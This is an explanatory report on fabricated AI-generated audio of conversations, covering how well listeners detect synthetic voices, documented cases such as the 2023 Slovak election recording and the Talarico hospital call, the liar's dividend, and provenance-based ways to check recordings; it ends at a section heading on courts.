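A test of isolated sentences shows that a forger can get a fairly convincing voice for each speaker, but it can't show whether a reply comes at the right moment, whether both people seem to be in the same room, or whether a voice stays consistent for ten minutes. Any remaining audible weakness may be in how the speakers interact.

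### What laboratory tests leave out

Asking listeners whether a voice is real alerts them that some voices are not. Barrington and colleagues point out that people outside the laboratory may pay less attention and be easier to fool. Lavan and colleagues, in their first experiment, had listeners rate how trustworthy voices sounded before telling them that some were synthetic. These listeners had no reason to be suspicious, and they gave cloned voices 59 out of 100 and real ones 57, which isn't a significant difference.

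Outside an experiment, people also hear a clip with a story about where it came from. Erscoi and Kinnunen told some participants that the clips came from a promising new technology and others that a malicious group had made them. The story had no reliable effect on accuracy. However, they told all participants to listen for artificial speech, so the experiment can't show how a story affects people who aren't listening for it.

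*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested speech that was itself the opening of a scam call about a bank, taxes or a prize. Its 22 participants judged 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds and were right only 37.5% of the time. Most participants labelled six of the eight synthetic clips as human and five of the eight human clips as AI. The experiment used only two human readers, who read out "um" and "uh" from a script, and amateurs may do this less naturally than a good synthetic voice. The result therefore does not establish that people are worse than chance at spotting synthetic scam calls.

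Those clips also had ordinary sound quality. A traditional phone line removes sound above about 3.4 kHz, which could hide faults in a synthetic voice and make a genuine one sound stranger. Many supposed leaks are phone calls, so researchers still need to test which effect is stronger.

The high share of fakes in laboratory tests, a common objection to them, may matter less than it seems. About half the clips in a typical experiment are fake, far more than most people meet in daily life. But Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, varied that share in experiments with 2,215 people and found no significant effect on how well they told real speeches from fake ones. They also found that fakes with synthetic audio were harder to spot than the same fakes with voice actors.

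Laboratory experiments also remove context that could help listeners. Someone who hears a politician's leaked call can ask whether the politician really holds the views expressed, or wait for a denial. But people who dislike the politician may want the call to be genuine and so not look for reasons to doubt it. Mai and colleagues list political affiliation, knowledge of the speaker and the number of people in the conversation among the factors their experiment left out.

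People can also question a live caller, but not a recording. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), 80.5% of people who had a video conversation with an AI agent said they realised within ten seconds that it was an AI. Many of their clues were visual, such as unnatural movement, and they estimated the time afterwards, so the figure is weak evidence about audio. For suspicious calls, Barrington and colleagues advise keeping the caller talking with open-ended questions, because their listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately.

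### Training and feedback

Brief training helps only a little. Mai and colleagues played five synthetic examples to half their participants beforehand, which raised a confidence-weighted accuracy score by less than four percentage points. Participants received no feedback and didn't improve over the 20 clips. Replaying a clip didn't help either.

Müller and Choong's game revealed the answer after every clip. Players were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds, while those who played more than 15 reached 71%. The improvement stopped after about 20 rounds, and some of it may have come from weaker players giving up. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners' brain responses to synthetic and human voices began to differ after a short training course, but their answers were no more accurate.

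People don't know which clues to trust. Mai and colleagues' participants mentioned pauses, tone and intonation whether their answers were right or wrong. In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, the least accurate listeners relied on breathing and inflection equally, while the most accurate favoured inflection. Advice to listen for missing breaths is now especially risky, because models such as VibeVoice can add breaths that aren't in the script.

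General experience with AI may be more useful. In Li and colleagues' game, the players most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time and the least familiar 64%. These players already differed in their familiarity with AI, so the result doesn't show that a course would have the same effect. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues report in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026) that skill at spotting fake faces doesn't seem to carry over to voices.

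Combining many people's judgements helped much more in Mai and colleagues' experiment. For a random pair of one fake and one genuine clip, the group's average rating identified the fake about 95% of the time, compared with about 75% for individual ratings. But averaging works only when people make different mistakes. In the scam-call experiment, many people made the same ones, and the majority was wrong about 11 of the 16 clips. Agreement among commenters that a recording "sounds real" is therefore weak evidence that it is authentic.

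### Knowing the speaker

A genuine recording for comparison can help listeners. Mai and colleagues gave their other participants pairs of clips with the same voice and words, one real and one fake, and the participants picked out the fake 86% of the time. Some of this gain comes from the format, since choosing between two clips is easier than judging one. Given the single-clip results, the usual statistical model of such tests predicts about 78% accuracy on pairs even if the comparison reveals nothing new. Someone investigating a supposed leak is also unlikely to have a real recording of the same sentences.

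Alali and Theodorakopoulos found that participants correctly identified fully synthetic speech 69.5% of the time when it imitated Donald Trump and 29.5% when they didn't know the speaker. However, there was only one fully synthetic Trump clip, which might have been a poor imitation. An earlier experiment they cite found a similar advantage, with 80% for familiar speakers and 50% for unfamiliar ones.

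Familiarity with the speaker's voice made almost no difference when only a word or two was fake. This makes sense, because most of the voice in such a clip is the speaker's, and recognising it may make the recording more convincing. A colleague or relative may do better by considering whether the person would have said those words in that way.

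## What harm have fabricated recordings done?

Fabricated recordings have damaged people's careers and spread false evidence of election fraud. The most famous fabricated conversation, in Slovakia in 2023, drew well over 100,000 views, but nobody has shown that it changed the election result. People have since used several other fake conversations to attack others' reputations, though headlines often overstate the evidence that AI made the recordings. Fraudsters and hoax emergency callers have mostly used a single cloned or synthetic voice, or fake video.

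### The Slovak election recording

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a video began to spread in which two people seemed to plan how to rig the vote. The voices resembled those of Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N. The video showed only a still image of the pair, with subtitles. For two minutes and 13 seconds the voices discussed buying Roma votes, manipulating the count and bribing journalists, according to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023).

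The day's events are known in some detail from an investigation by Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*:

| Time on 28 September | Event |
|---|---|
| After 10:00 | Someone creates the video file, according to its metadata |
| 11:43 | The Russian news agency RIA Novosti reports a claim by Russian intelligence that the US is manipulating the Slovak election |
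| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwards the video to his Telegram channel from a hidden account called "Gabika Ha" |
| About 15:00 | Peter Marček, a former MP, posts it on two Facebook accounts |
| 15:45 | Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP start work on it |
| About 16:00 | Slovak police publish a general warning about AI fakes |
| Shortly before 22:00 | AFP publishes its conclusion that the conversation is not authentic |

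Šimečka called the recording a "colossal, evident piece of nonsense", in ANSA's translation (*Disinformation alarm in Slovakia fuelled by IA*, 2023). Tódová's editor also denounced it. Tódová first heard it when a fan sent it to her, and she thought it too silly for anyone to believe. Then friends told her that their university-educated colleagues believed it and were sharing it.

Slovak law bans campaigning and polling in the 48 hours before an election. The Dial reports that this kept officials and the media from saying anything specific about the clip, and the police warning named nobody. But Denník N and AFP both called the recording fake before the vote, and Facebook labelled it the same day. TikTok was the first platform to act on a request from the Slovak media regulator, and Meta began blocking posts late that evening. Telegram left the video up, and Marček's post was still on Facebook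 in November.

The technical evidence is fairly thin. AFP's Robert Barca knew of no affordable and reliable detector for AI audio, so he consulted experts and pointed out passages with unnatural intonation. Interior ministry analysts noticed the speakers' unnatural tempo. Tódová's voice leaves several sentences unfinished and pauses too long before replying, faults that can come from joining separately made lines. Josef Šlerka, a data analyst who agreed that the video was not authentic, said it was impossible to tell whether someone had dubbed existing material with AI or trained a model to generate the audio. There is good evidence that the conversation never happened and that someone used AI, but not that every word was synthetic.

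Investigators also failed to find the maker. They traced the video no further than the "Gabika Ha" account, whose posts Harabin had forwarded 27 times before. Harabin said he didn't remember sharing the video. Daniel Milo, who ran the interior ministry's centre for combating hybrid threats, suspected Russia because its intelligence service had made claims similar to those in the clip that day, but he said he couldn't prove a connection. According to the timings above, RIA Novosti carried the Russian statement before Harabin's post, which contradicts The Dial's account that the statement was a response to the recording and came two hours after he shared it.

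The recording reached a substantial but not enormous audience. Marček's posts received about 50,000 views and 3,236 reshares. Barca counted more than 100,000 views in total, plus another 30,000 for one Instagram post. Harabin's Telegram post had about 13,000 views. People also emailed the recording with a transcript, and nobody could count how many heard it by email or in closed groups.

### Did the recording change the result?

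Robert Fico's party, Smer, won the election, and some commentators called it the first one swung by deepfakes. In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, de Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue that this explanation is too simple because many voters already wanted what Fico was offering. They point to years of pro-Russian disinformation, long-standing sympathy for Russia, fatigue with the war in Ukraine and very low trust in institutions. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election.

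The argument that the recording decided the election rests partly on exit polls that put Šimečka ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik think the polls probably understated Fico's support because his more distrustful voters were less willing to talk to pollsters. More fundamentally, exit polls ask people how they have just voted, so anyone the recording had won over two days earlier would already count as a Fico voter. A gap between the exit polls and the result therefore suggests polling error and is not evidence that the recording changed votes.

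The recording is very unlikely to account for all of Fico's winning margin. Official results put his party, Smer, about 148,000 votes ahead of Progressive Slovakia. Each person who switched from Progressive Slovakia to Smer would change the gap by two votes, so the recording would have needed to switch about 74,000 people. Even if every view came from a different voter, that is about half of the viewers counted on Facebook, Instagram and Telegram, and many of them must have been Fico supporters already.

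A smaller effect could still have mattered, because Fico's coalition needed the Slovak National Party for its majority, and that party cleared the 5% threshold for entering parliament by fewer than 20,000 votes. The recording might have persuaded some non-voters to turn out. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, a paper written in early 2024, claims that AI-generated misinformation played a key role in mobilising disenchanted voters, but calls its analysis speculative. To test this, researchers would need to compare people who heard the recording with similar people who didn't, which none of these accounts does.

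Existing distrust makes the recording's effect harder to judge. According to surveys that de Nadal and Jančárik cite, more than half of Slovaks believed disinformation about election manipulation. Those people were probably more willing to believe the recording, but it could also change their views less. Its main effect may have been to give them what sounded like proof of something they already suspected.

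De Nadal and Jančárik don't conclude that the recording was harmless. They are most concerned about private messaging apps, where researchers can't measure how far a fake spreads, and about politicians who present fakes as genuine. Marček's post began "If this recording is real, and I have no doubt of that", which let him make the accusation and still be able to back away from it. When asked later where he had found the video, he said he received about 300 messages and posted what he liked.

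### Other invented plots

A recording that circulated on Facebook in February 2024 supposedly captured the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, on the phone shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. He seems to ask someone to take his parents to Spain or the Caribbean before the attack, which implies that he protected his family while other Ukrainians stayed in danger. The recording never identifies the other person, so no second participant could deny the call.

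Myth Detector's *The Phone Conversation in Which Zelensky Allegedly Plans to Evacuate His Parents* reports that fact-checkers judged the recording to be fabricated and probably AI-generated, although their tools did not all agree. One detector gave a 73% likelihood that AI had made it, while another was affected by background noise and gave different results for different parts. One team at WITNESS, an organisation that helps verify media, found no clear traces of AI but suspected filtering and other manipulation. A second team used two voice-recognition tools to compare the voice with ten of Zelensky's speeches, and both results suggested a fake. A mismatch with a person's known voice is useful evidence against a recording, but it does not show that AI made it, because an impressionist could also produce a mismatch.

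A forger can also spread an invented call without faking a recording of it, by faking a video of a trusted presenter reporting it. In July 2026 a TikTok video showed what looked like the American television host Rachel Maddow presenting the transcript of a call between Donald Trump and Pam Bondi, the former attorney general. There is no evidence that anyone recorded such a call or that Maddow reported one, as Payne (2026) explains in *Rachel Maddow Did NOT Broadcast Transcript of Call Between Pam Bondi, Trump*. A detector rated the video 83.6% likely to be AI-generated.

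On 19 November 2024, the day before the state election in Maharashtra, India, the Bharatiya Janata Party released several supposedly leaked audio clips that appeared to implicate two opposition leaders in a bitcoin fraud. In one, a voice attributed to Supriya Sule tells an associate to "cash all the bitcoins". India TV reported that fact-checkers had flagged the clips as probably AI-generated. The clips are closer to single-voice recordings than to conversations, but as in the Slovak case, they appeared just before an election and politicians helped spread them.

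### Damage to reputation

The South Korean actor Kim Soo-hyun suffered some of the heaviest losses linked to an allegedly fabricated recording. On 7 May 2025, the YouTube channel HoverLab and a lawyer for the family of Kim Sae-ron, an actor who had died that February, played an audio file at a press conference. HoverLab said it was a conversation between Kim Sae-ron and an acquaintance, according to SBS Star's *Police End 7-Month Probe Into Kim Sae-ron Audio*. In the recording, a voice attributed to Kim Sae-ron describes a relationship with Kim Soo-hyun that began when she was in middle school. His representatives immediately called the recording an AI fake.

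South Korea's National Forensic Service couldn't determine whether AI had altered the audio, because the file was noisy and wasn't the original. The police still concluded that it was fabricated, based on how the file had spread, statements from those involved, signs of tampering in related chat messages, and conflicting versions of the recording, according to The Korea Times' *AI-fabricated witch hunt against Kim Soo-hyun may be 1st of many* (2026). The actor's lawyer says the source gave different people completely different versions of what was supposedly the same conversation. Such conflicting versions are strong evidence that someone tampered with at least one of them, but they don't show that AI generated the voice.

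Prosecutors indicted HoverLab's head, Kim Se-ui, in June 2026 on charges including defamation. According to Herald Business, they said he had distorted materials and used fabricated content without basic checks. He denies the charges, and his trial was still under way in November, when the actor Kim Soo-hyun testified (The Korea Times, *Kim Soo-hyun testifies in trial of YouTuber accused of spreading false allegations*, 2026). Police have cleared Kim Soo-hyun of violating the Child Welfare Act.

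The allegations led Kim Soo-hyun to suspend his career. A watch brand also sued him for a refund of about $420,000, but a Seoul court rejected the claim in August 2026, according to The Korea Daily's *Kim Soo-hyun Advertiser Lawsuit Victory* (2026).

The recording can't have caused all of this damage. The Korea Times article cites 2,026 news articles about the allegations as a sign of how AI-made audio can sway opinion, but the press published them between 10 and 17 March 2025, almost two months before HoverLab played the file. The actor's press conference on 31 March also came before the recording was played. The audio probably made an existing accusation more believable and kept it in the news. The Korea Times article also argues that the recording gave mainstream reporters something they could justify quoting. This is plausible, but the press had already covered the allegations heavily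 without it in March.

A fabricated phone call in India made the politician Swati Maliwal look manipulative and suggested that the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee was paid for his journalism. Maliwal, a member of parliament, had accused an aide to Delhi's chief minister of assaulting her. Police arrested the aide in May 2024, and he denied the accusation. In the recording, voices attributed to Maliwal and Rathee discuss the assault, and she asks him not to make a video about it. They then discuss whether his "payments" are arriving on time.

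Two AI detection tools flagged the audio of a supposed call between Swati Maliwal and Dhruv Rathee as synthetic, according to NDTV's *Phone Call Between Swati Maliwal, Dhruv Rathee Viral?*. Deccan Chronicle's *Deepfake tech used to create this call between Swati Maliwal, Dhruv Rathee* reports that fact-checkers also heard a sudden cut nine seconds in, followed by two overlapping voices. They found no mention of the call in the press or on either person's social media accounts. That absence is weak evidence, since people rarely announce private calls, but the cut and the detector results together make a reasonable case that the audio is synthetic.

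A more recent case comes from Pakistan. On 10 August 2026, an Instagram page posted a purported recording of a WhatsApp group quarrel between two politicians from former prime minister Imran Khan's party. A voice attributed to Senator Mashal Yousafzai accuses Salman Akram Raja, the party's secretary general, of taking money over election tickets and misusing Khan's social media account. The other voice replies that his life is an "open book". Several major news organisations reported on the recording, mostly describing it as alleged. One Facebook video of it had about 18,000 views when fact-checkers looked.

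Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking site, judged the recording likely to be fake. A team at Northwestern University ran 70 detection models on it, and 45 rated it as probably synthetic. More models flagged the first half (63 of 70) than the second (39 of 70). Two human analysts thought the halves were separate recordings joined together, because the background noise changed and the audio didn't sound like a genuine conversation.

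The difference in background noise that the analysts noticed would be more convincing if someone had presented the audio as a phone call. People often argue in WhatsApp groups by sending voice messages, and genuine messages recorded in different rooms would also have different background noise. The detector results don't depend on this, but they don't rule out that only part of the exchange is synthetic. Neither politician answered Soch Fact Check's questions, so the case also lacks the two denials that helped settle the Slovak one, and "likely fake" seems about right.

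Single-voice recordings can do as much damage. In January 2024, a clip spread in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks in private. The school district removed him from the school while it investigated, and he received threats. In April, Baltimore County police arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, and said he had faked the recording with AI after Eiswert began looking into Darien's possible misuse of school money. Forensic analysts found signs of AI-generated speech, with background noise that someone had added afterwards.

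In 2025 Darien received a four-month jail sentence for disrupting school operations. He entered an Alford plea, accepting that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him but not admitting guilt. The case is unusually well documented because investigators had a suspect, a motive and digital records as well as the recording itself. It also shows that a fabricated recording can do harm even when its target isn't famous. A recording of a local person can be more damaging because everyone who hears it knows them, and there may be no national fact-checker to correct it.

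On 4 December 2026 the mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass, said that another single-voice clip, a recording of her voice circulating online, was "fake" and "AI-generated", and called its language deeply offensive. Newsroom America's *Mayor Bass Says Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake* (2026) includes her statement but no independent analysis. She may well be right, but her denial is the only public evidence so far, so the clip remains an alleged fake until someone examines the audio.

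Two other single-voice fakes imitated leaks from the US government. One, in 2025, imitated Vice President JD Vance criticising Elon Musk. DW's *Audio of JD Vance criticizing Elon Musk real?* reports that Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher, said the voice didn't match Vance's and warned of a growing trend of fabricated leaks. The other imitated Trump talking about Venezuela and the Epstein files. Briceño (2026), in *This isn't leaked audio of Donald Trump talking about Epstein and Venezuela*, traced it to a November 2025 TikTok post made with OpenAI's video generator Sora. It was still misleading people in January 2026, when the US capture of Venezuela's leader had put the country in the news.

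### Fraud with an invented meeting or call

The best-known fraud with several fake participants used video. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup joined what seemed to be a video meeting with the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million, or US$25 million. Hong Kong police said everyone else in the meeting was fake. They believed the fraudsters had taken existing videos of the staff and added synthetic voices.

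The employee was at first suspicious of the message asking for a secret transaction, but dropped those doubts after seeing and hearing what seemed to be familiar colleagues. This case supports the idea that extra speakers add credibility. But the employee could also see faces, so we can't tell how well the voices would have worked alone. The fraudsters also presented the meeting as live, not as a recording.

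Criminals using audio alone usually need only one voice, because a caller who pretends to be the boss can answer questions and apply pressure. In 2019 the insurer Euler Hermes said that a fraudster had used AI to imitate the head of a German company on the phone and persuaded the chief executive of its British subsidiary to transfer €220,000.

Fabricated recordings of conversations could also be used in other frauds. Someone could send an accountant a fake recording of two directors approving a payment, or alter a real call so that a customer seems to accept a contract. Ahmed and colleagues list telecommunication fraud and corporate espionage among the risks of fake conversations, but the only real incident they describe is the Slovak one. These frauds are plausible, but there is no well-documented example, so it is unclear how often they work. Companies have good reasons to keep such losses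 quiet, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that these frauds don't happen.

### False emergency calls

Swatting means reporting an invented shooting, bomb or other emergency so that armed police rush to someone's address. It was dangerous long before voice cloning. In 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, killed an unarmed man, Andrew Finch, after a hoax caller claimed to be holding hostages at his address.

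Swatters increasingly use AI to generate voices or sound effects for hoax emergency calls, according to Diaz's (2026) NPR report, *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers*. A synthetic voice hides the caller's own, and screams or gunshots in the background make it riskier for the dispatcher to wait. Even a dispatcher who suspects a hoax may have to send help, because ignoring a real shooting would be far worse than responding to a fake one, so a hoax can waste police time even if it doesn't fully convince anyone.

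These calls only partly fit the subject, because just one voice in the conversation is synthetic and the caller presents it as a live emergency, not a recording. A swatter could go further and play the dispatcher a fabricated scene, such as a violent argument between two people. Models that generate several voices and background sound together make this feasible, although a prepared scene can't answer a dispatcher's questions. Single-voice AI hoaxes are already a practical problem, while playing a fabricated scene is, for now, a plausible method.

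### How common are these cases?

There is no good estimate of how many fabricated conversations people have presented as real. The cases described here show that the practice exists in several countries and languages, but they are not enough to calculate a rate or a trend. The evidence that the audio is synthetic is also stronger in some cases than in others, so even a total would depend on whether it included "likely" fakes.

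The AI Incident Database gathers news reports about harm involving AI, but neither it nor other existing collections of incidents directly count fabricated recordings. Its material on the Slovak election includes reports about other fakes that imitated only Šimečka, such as clips in which he seemed to promise higher beer prices. One entry may therefore cover several recordings, and a rise in entries may reflect more press interest as well as more fakes.

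In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined deepfakes collected by the magazine WIRED and found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78. The collection wasn't limited to audio, so it can't provide a count of fake conversations, but it does show that the total number of deepfakes can be much higher than the number meant to deceive.

Counts of deceptive fakes are biased towards those that somebody caught. A fabricated recording is usually publicly identified as fake only if it spreads widely, its target notices and objects, and a journalist or investigator has the time and skill to examine it. Recordings of politicians and celebrities are more likely to meet these conditions. A fake used privately in a divorce, a workplace dispute or a blackmail attempt may never reach a fact-checker, and one that nobody detects will continue to be treated as genuine.

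The number of undetected fabrications could be small or very large. If investigators have exposed ten fabricated conversations and they catch half of all fakes, there have been about 20 in total. If they catch one in 100, there have been about 1,000. Nobody knows what share they catch, and it may be falling as the audio improves.

Exposed fakes are also probably cruder than those that escape notice. The Slovak recording had odd pauses, and the Indian one had an audible cut. Newer models that generate a whole exchange at once may avoid both faults, so a list of known cases probably makes fabricated conversations look easier to spot than they are. A few recordings listed as fakes may also be real, because detectors sometimes flag genuine speech and a person caught on tape can falsely blame AI.

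There is stronger evidence that these recordings have harmed individuals than that they have affected elections. Police and court records and lost work can show what happened to a particular person, though the Korean case shows that it is still easy to blame a recording for damage that came earlier. An election result has too many other causes to trace a recording's effect in this way. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence from 2024 and concluded that people had overestimated generative AI's influence on election outcomes and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more.

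That conclusion fits the Slovak figures, but it may not hold everywhere. De Nadal and Jančárik point out that research showing low consumption of online misinformation often covers only a few countries, where people may trust the news more than Slovaks do. They also argue that a small group of believers can have disproportionate political influence. A fake that reaches relatively few people can therefore still matter if it comes through a private channel they trust, shortly before a close vote, and a politician tells them it is real.

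## What happens when a recording's authenticity is disputed?

In October 2026, a recorded phone call seemed to show that an Ohio psychiatric hospital had treated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. The claim was false. It is still unclear whether AI generated any of the audio, but this mattered less because the best evidence against the claim did not depend on how the recording sounded.

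### The Talarico call

On 30 September, Talarico said he had the flu, and he stayed out of public view until 9 October. His opponent, Ken Paxton, alleged that he was having a mental breakdown (Klibanoff, 2026, *How Ken Paxton’s allies ignited an anti-Talarico conspiracy*). Rhein Amacher, who says he worked on Donald Trump's 2024 campaign, then phoned the Lindner Center of Hope, a psychiatric hospital in Mason, Ohio. He later admitted posing as a cousin called Tim and making up a patient code. The influencer Nick Sortor posted 47 seconds of the call and said an employee had confirmed that Talarico had been a patient, according to Raw Story's *MAGA operative's Talarico denial explodes in his face* (2026).

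Current Revolt, a right-leaning Texas outlet, obtained a longer version of six minutes and 40 seconds. Townhall's *The Full Audio of the Talarico-Ohio Mental Health Center Call* (2026) reproduces parts of it. The employee first says she doesn't see the name, so "maybe he's been discharged". When Amacher asks whether Talarico was there, the employee says "he could have been" and explains that she isn't at the right computer. After a long hold, she reports that nobody of that name is in the building or has left in the last four days. About ten seconds later she says, "Looks like he was just discharged this evening." Sortor's clip came from the end of the call, so people who heard only it missed her earlier answers.

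The dates didn't fit either. Amacher said that "this evening" meant Saturday 10 October, but Talarico was at a festival in Austin on Friday and at a concert in Dallas on Saturday night. If the recording were right, he would have had to interrupt a stay in an Ohio hospital to meet voters in Texas, go back, and leave again in time for the concert. Amacher also wrote that the employee had said the discharge happened within the previous 24 to 48 hours, and Sortor posted that it happened "earlier this week", but neither phrase is in the recording.

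The hospital said on 11 October that Talarico had "never received treatment" there. Some people who believed the rumour replied that he could have been admitted without being treated. Klibanoff reported that the hospital confirmed he had never been a patient, which rules this out. Talarico said he had never been to Ohio and gave *The New York Times* footage from his home security cameras to show where he had been.

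By then, White House officials and Elon Musk had shared the story. IBTimes UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026) describes an analysis that found 605 copied or nearly identical posts about it on X, but no independent proof that anyone had coordinated them.

### Was the audio synthetic?

The published evidence that AI generated the audio is weak. In the opinion piece *MAGA's Sweet Dream Of James Talarico Mental Hospital Scandal Dashed*, Pennacchia (2026) reports that an X user found part of the audio was "likely AI" and that others who checked agreed. She ran her own check and got the same result for the passage about the discharge. If these checks are right, someone replaced or added one crucial answer in a real call. Townhall's *About That Audio of the James Talarico Phone Call* (2026), an article hostile to Talarico, also allowed that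 the call might be "completely fabricated", or that the employee might have got the date wrong.

People who upload the same clip to the same detector, or to similar ones, will tend to get the same errors, so their matching results are not independent confirmation. Detectors can wrongly flag genuine speech, especially when the sound is poor. They can also miss fakes, so a verdict of "real" wouldn't have settled the matter. Hany Farid, the forensics researcher who examined the supposed Vance leak, said in July 2026 that deepfakes were evading tools he had created, according to Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

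A genuine recording of a confused employee would contain the same contradiction. The employee sounds unsure throughout the call and asks what day it is just before she gives the crucial answer. She might have misread an entry, looked up the wrong patient, or told a persistent caller what he seemed to expect.

Amacher's confirmation that he made the call is some evidence that it took place, because it would be strange to invent a call and then admit to lying during it. But he had an interest in the story, and his word can't establish that every sentence in the file is authentic. The longer version can't either. It also contains the disputed answer, but if both versions came from one file, an edit to that file would appear in both. A recording made by the hospital's own phone system would be far better evidence, as would an account from the employee.

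Talarico's alibi shows that what the employee seems to say about him is false, whether she said it or software generated it. It can't show whether the recording is authentic, because he isn't one of the speakers. The alibi was still a stronger defence than the claim about AI. If he had relied on that claim and the hospital had then found an identical recording in its phone system, many people would have concluded that he had been a patient.

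### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term in *Deep Fakes*, an article they first circulated in 2018. They argued that as the public learns how convincing fakes can be, liars will find it easier to cast doubt on real evidence. This can work even if nobody has made a fake, as long as people know that someone could have.

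In *The Liar's Dividend*, published online by the *American Political Science Review* in 2024, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by dismissing real scandals as misinformation. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read reports or watched video about real scandals involving politicians. Some then saw a made-up response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation, and the researchers compared their support for the politician with that of participants who saw no such response.

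The false denials used two strategies. One created uncertainty by suggesting that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other rallied supporters by blaming the story on political opponents. When participants had read about the scandal, both strategies raised support for the politician among opponents as well as supporters, and worked better than apologising or staying silent. They had little or no effect when participants had seen the scandal on video. The denials didn't measurably reduce participants' general trust in the media, at least in the short term.

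The experiments didn't test audio, and it isn't clear whether the results would be closer to those for text or video. A recording lets people hear a familiar voice, which is more vivid than a written report. But a leaked call has no faces or surroundings to check, and most people have now heard of voice cloning. The results would probably be closer to text for a muffled call from an anonymous source and closer to video for a clear recording of a public speech. The video result may also be out of date, since participants answered before convincing synthetic video became cheap and common.

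The experiments didn't cover recordings of conversations, where a second person heard what was said. A politician can dismiss a recording of a single voice, but if the other person in a conversation confirms it, the denial becomes much harder to believe. The liar's dividend should therefore be largest when both speakers have a reason to lie.

In a case from India, experts contradicted part of a politician's denial but could not settle the rest. In April 2023, the leader of the Bharatiya Janata Party in Tamil Nadu released two clips in which a voice attributed to Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, the state's finance minister, criticised his own party. In one, the voice accused party figures of illegally amassing a fortune. Rajan said the clips were fabricated. Experts who examined them for the news site Rest of World agreed that the second clip was authentic but couldn't reach a firm conclusion about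 the first, which was noisier. The finding about the second clip makes Rajan's denial of the first less credible, but it doesn't show that the first is real, because someone could release a genuine clip alongside a fake one to make the fake more believable.

Companies can try the same defence. The family of Walter Huang, who died in a 2018 crash while using Tesla's Autopilot, sued the company and cited recorded remarks by Elon Musk about the system's safety, including one he made on stage at a conference. Tesla's lawyers declined to confirm that the remarks were authentic, partly because Musk, like many public figures, is often the subject of deepfakes. In 2023 the judge, Evette Pennypacker, called this argument "deeply troubling", since it would let famous people avoid responsibility for anything they said on tape. She tentatively ordered Musk to testify under oath about whether he had made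 the remarks.

A bare denial is weak evidence because honest and dishonest people both have reason to make one. Suppose everyone targeted with a fake says "that's AI", and four in five people caught on a genuine recording say the same. A denial then raises the odds that a recording is fake by only a quarter. A denial that includes something checkable, such as a phone log or the name of a witness, is much stronger evidence because a liar who offers it risks exposure.

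### Checking a recording without relying on its sound

As synthetic speech improves, investigators will have to depend more on evidence about how a recording came to exist. Each kind of evidence answers a different question:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Original file and device | When and how someone made the file, and sometimes whether they edited it | Whether the sound reaching the microphone was real |
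| Call records | That two numbers were connected, when, and for how long | What anyone said, and who held the phones |
| Speakers' whereabouts | Whether they could have had the conversation | Whether they did have it |
| Participants and witnesses | What people remember saying or hearing | Exact words, and whether the witnesses are honest |
| Uncut version | What came before and after the clip | Whether someone altered the longer version too |

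The original file is usually the best place to start. Messaging apps often recompress audio and remove information about when and how someone recorded it, so examiners may learn very little from a copy that has passed through several group chats. In the Korean case involving Kim Soo-hyun, the lack of an original was one reason the forensic service couldn't reach a conclusion. A person who claims to have made a recording should normally be able to produce the file and the phone, and should explain any refusal.

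In 2020, the lawyer Byron James described a British custody dispute in which the mother submitted a recording of a phone call where the father seemed to threaten her. James's team obtained the original audio file and found that someone had edited the recording to include words the father hadn't used. The mother had apparently learned how to do this from software and online tutorials. Without the original file, the father would have had only his own denial to set against the recording.

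An original, unedited file can still contain a conversation that never took place, because someone can play synthetic audio through a loudspeaker and record it on an ordinary phone. Investigators also use hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since the hash was calculated, but it can't show that the file was authentic at that point.

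Call records can show that a call never happened, but they seldom reveal that a recording of a real call was altered. If someone inserted a sentence, the recording may be longer than the call in the phone company's records, but replacing "not yet" with "go ahead" barely changes the length. Calls made through an app may not appear in the phone company's records at all, so investigators may need the app's own log from one of the phones.

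In the Talarico dispute, a log showing a call of nearly seven minutes from Amacher's phone to the hospital would make a full fabrication very unlikely, but it would not prove that the employee gave the disputed answer. She could say whether she did, although she might not remember or might be reluctant to admit discussing a patient with a stranger. The hospital's own recording, if it has one, would be the most decisive evidence, because someone trying to make Talarico look bad would have had no chance to edit it.

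Much of this evidence, such as phone records, is private. Journalists can ask for it, but only a court can order someone to produce it. Investigators exposed the fake recording of the Maryland principal Eric Eiswert partly because police could obtain digital records that the people sharing the clip couldn't. Public disputes therefore often end with only a probable answer. A court case may produce a firm answer, but months after the recording has caused harm.

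### How courts admit recordings

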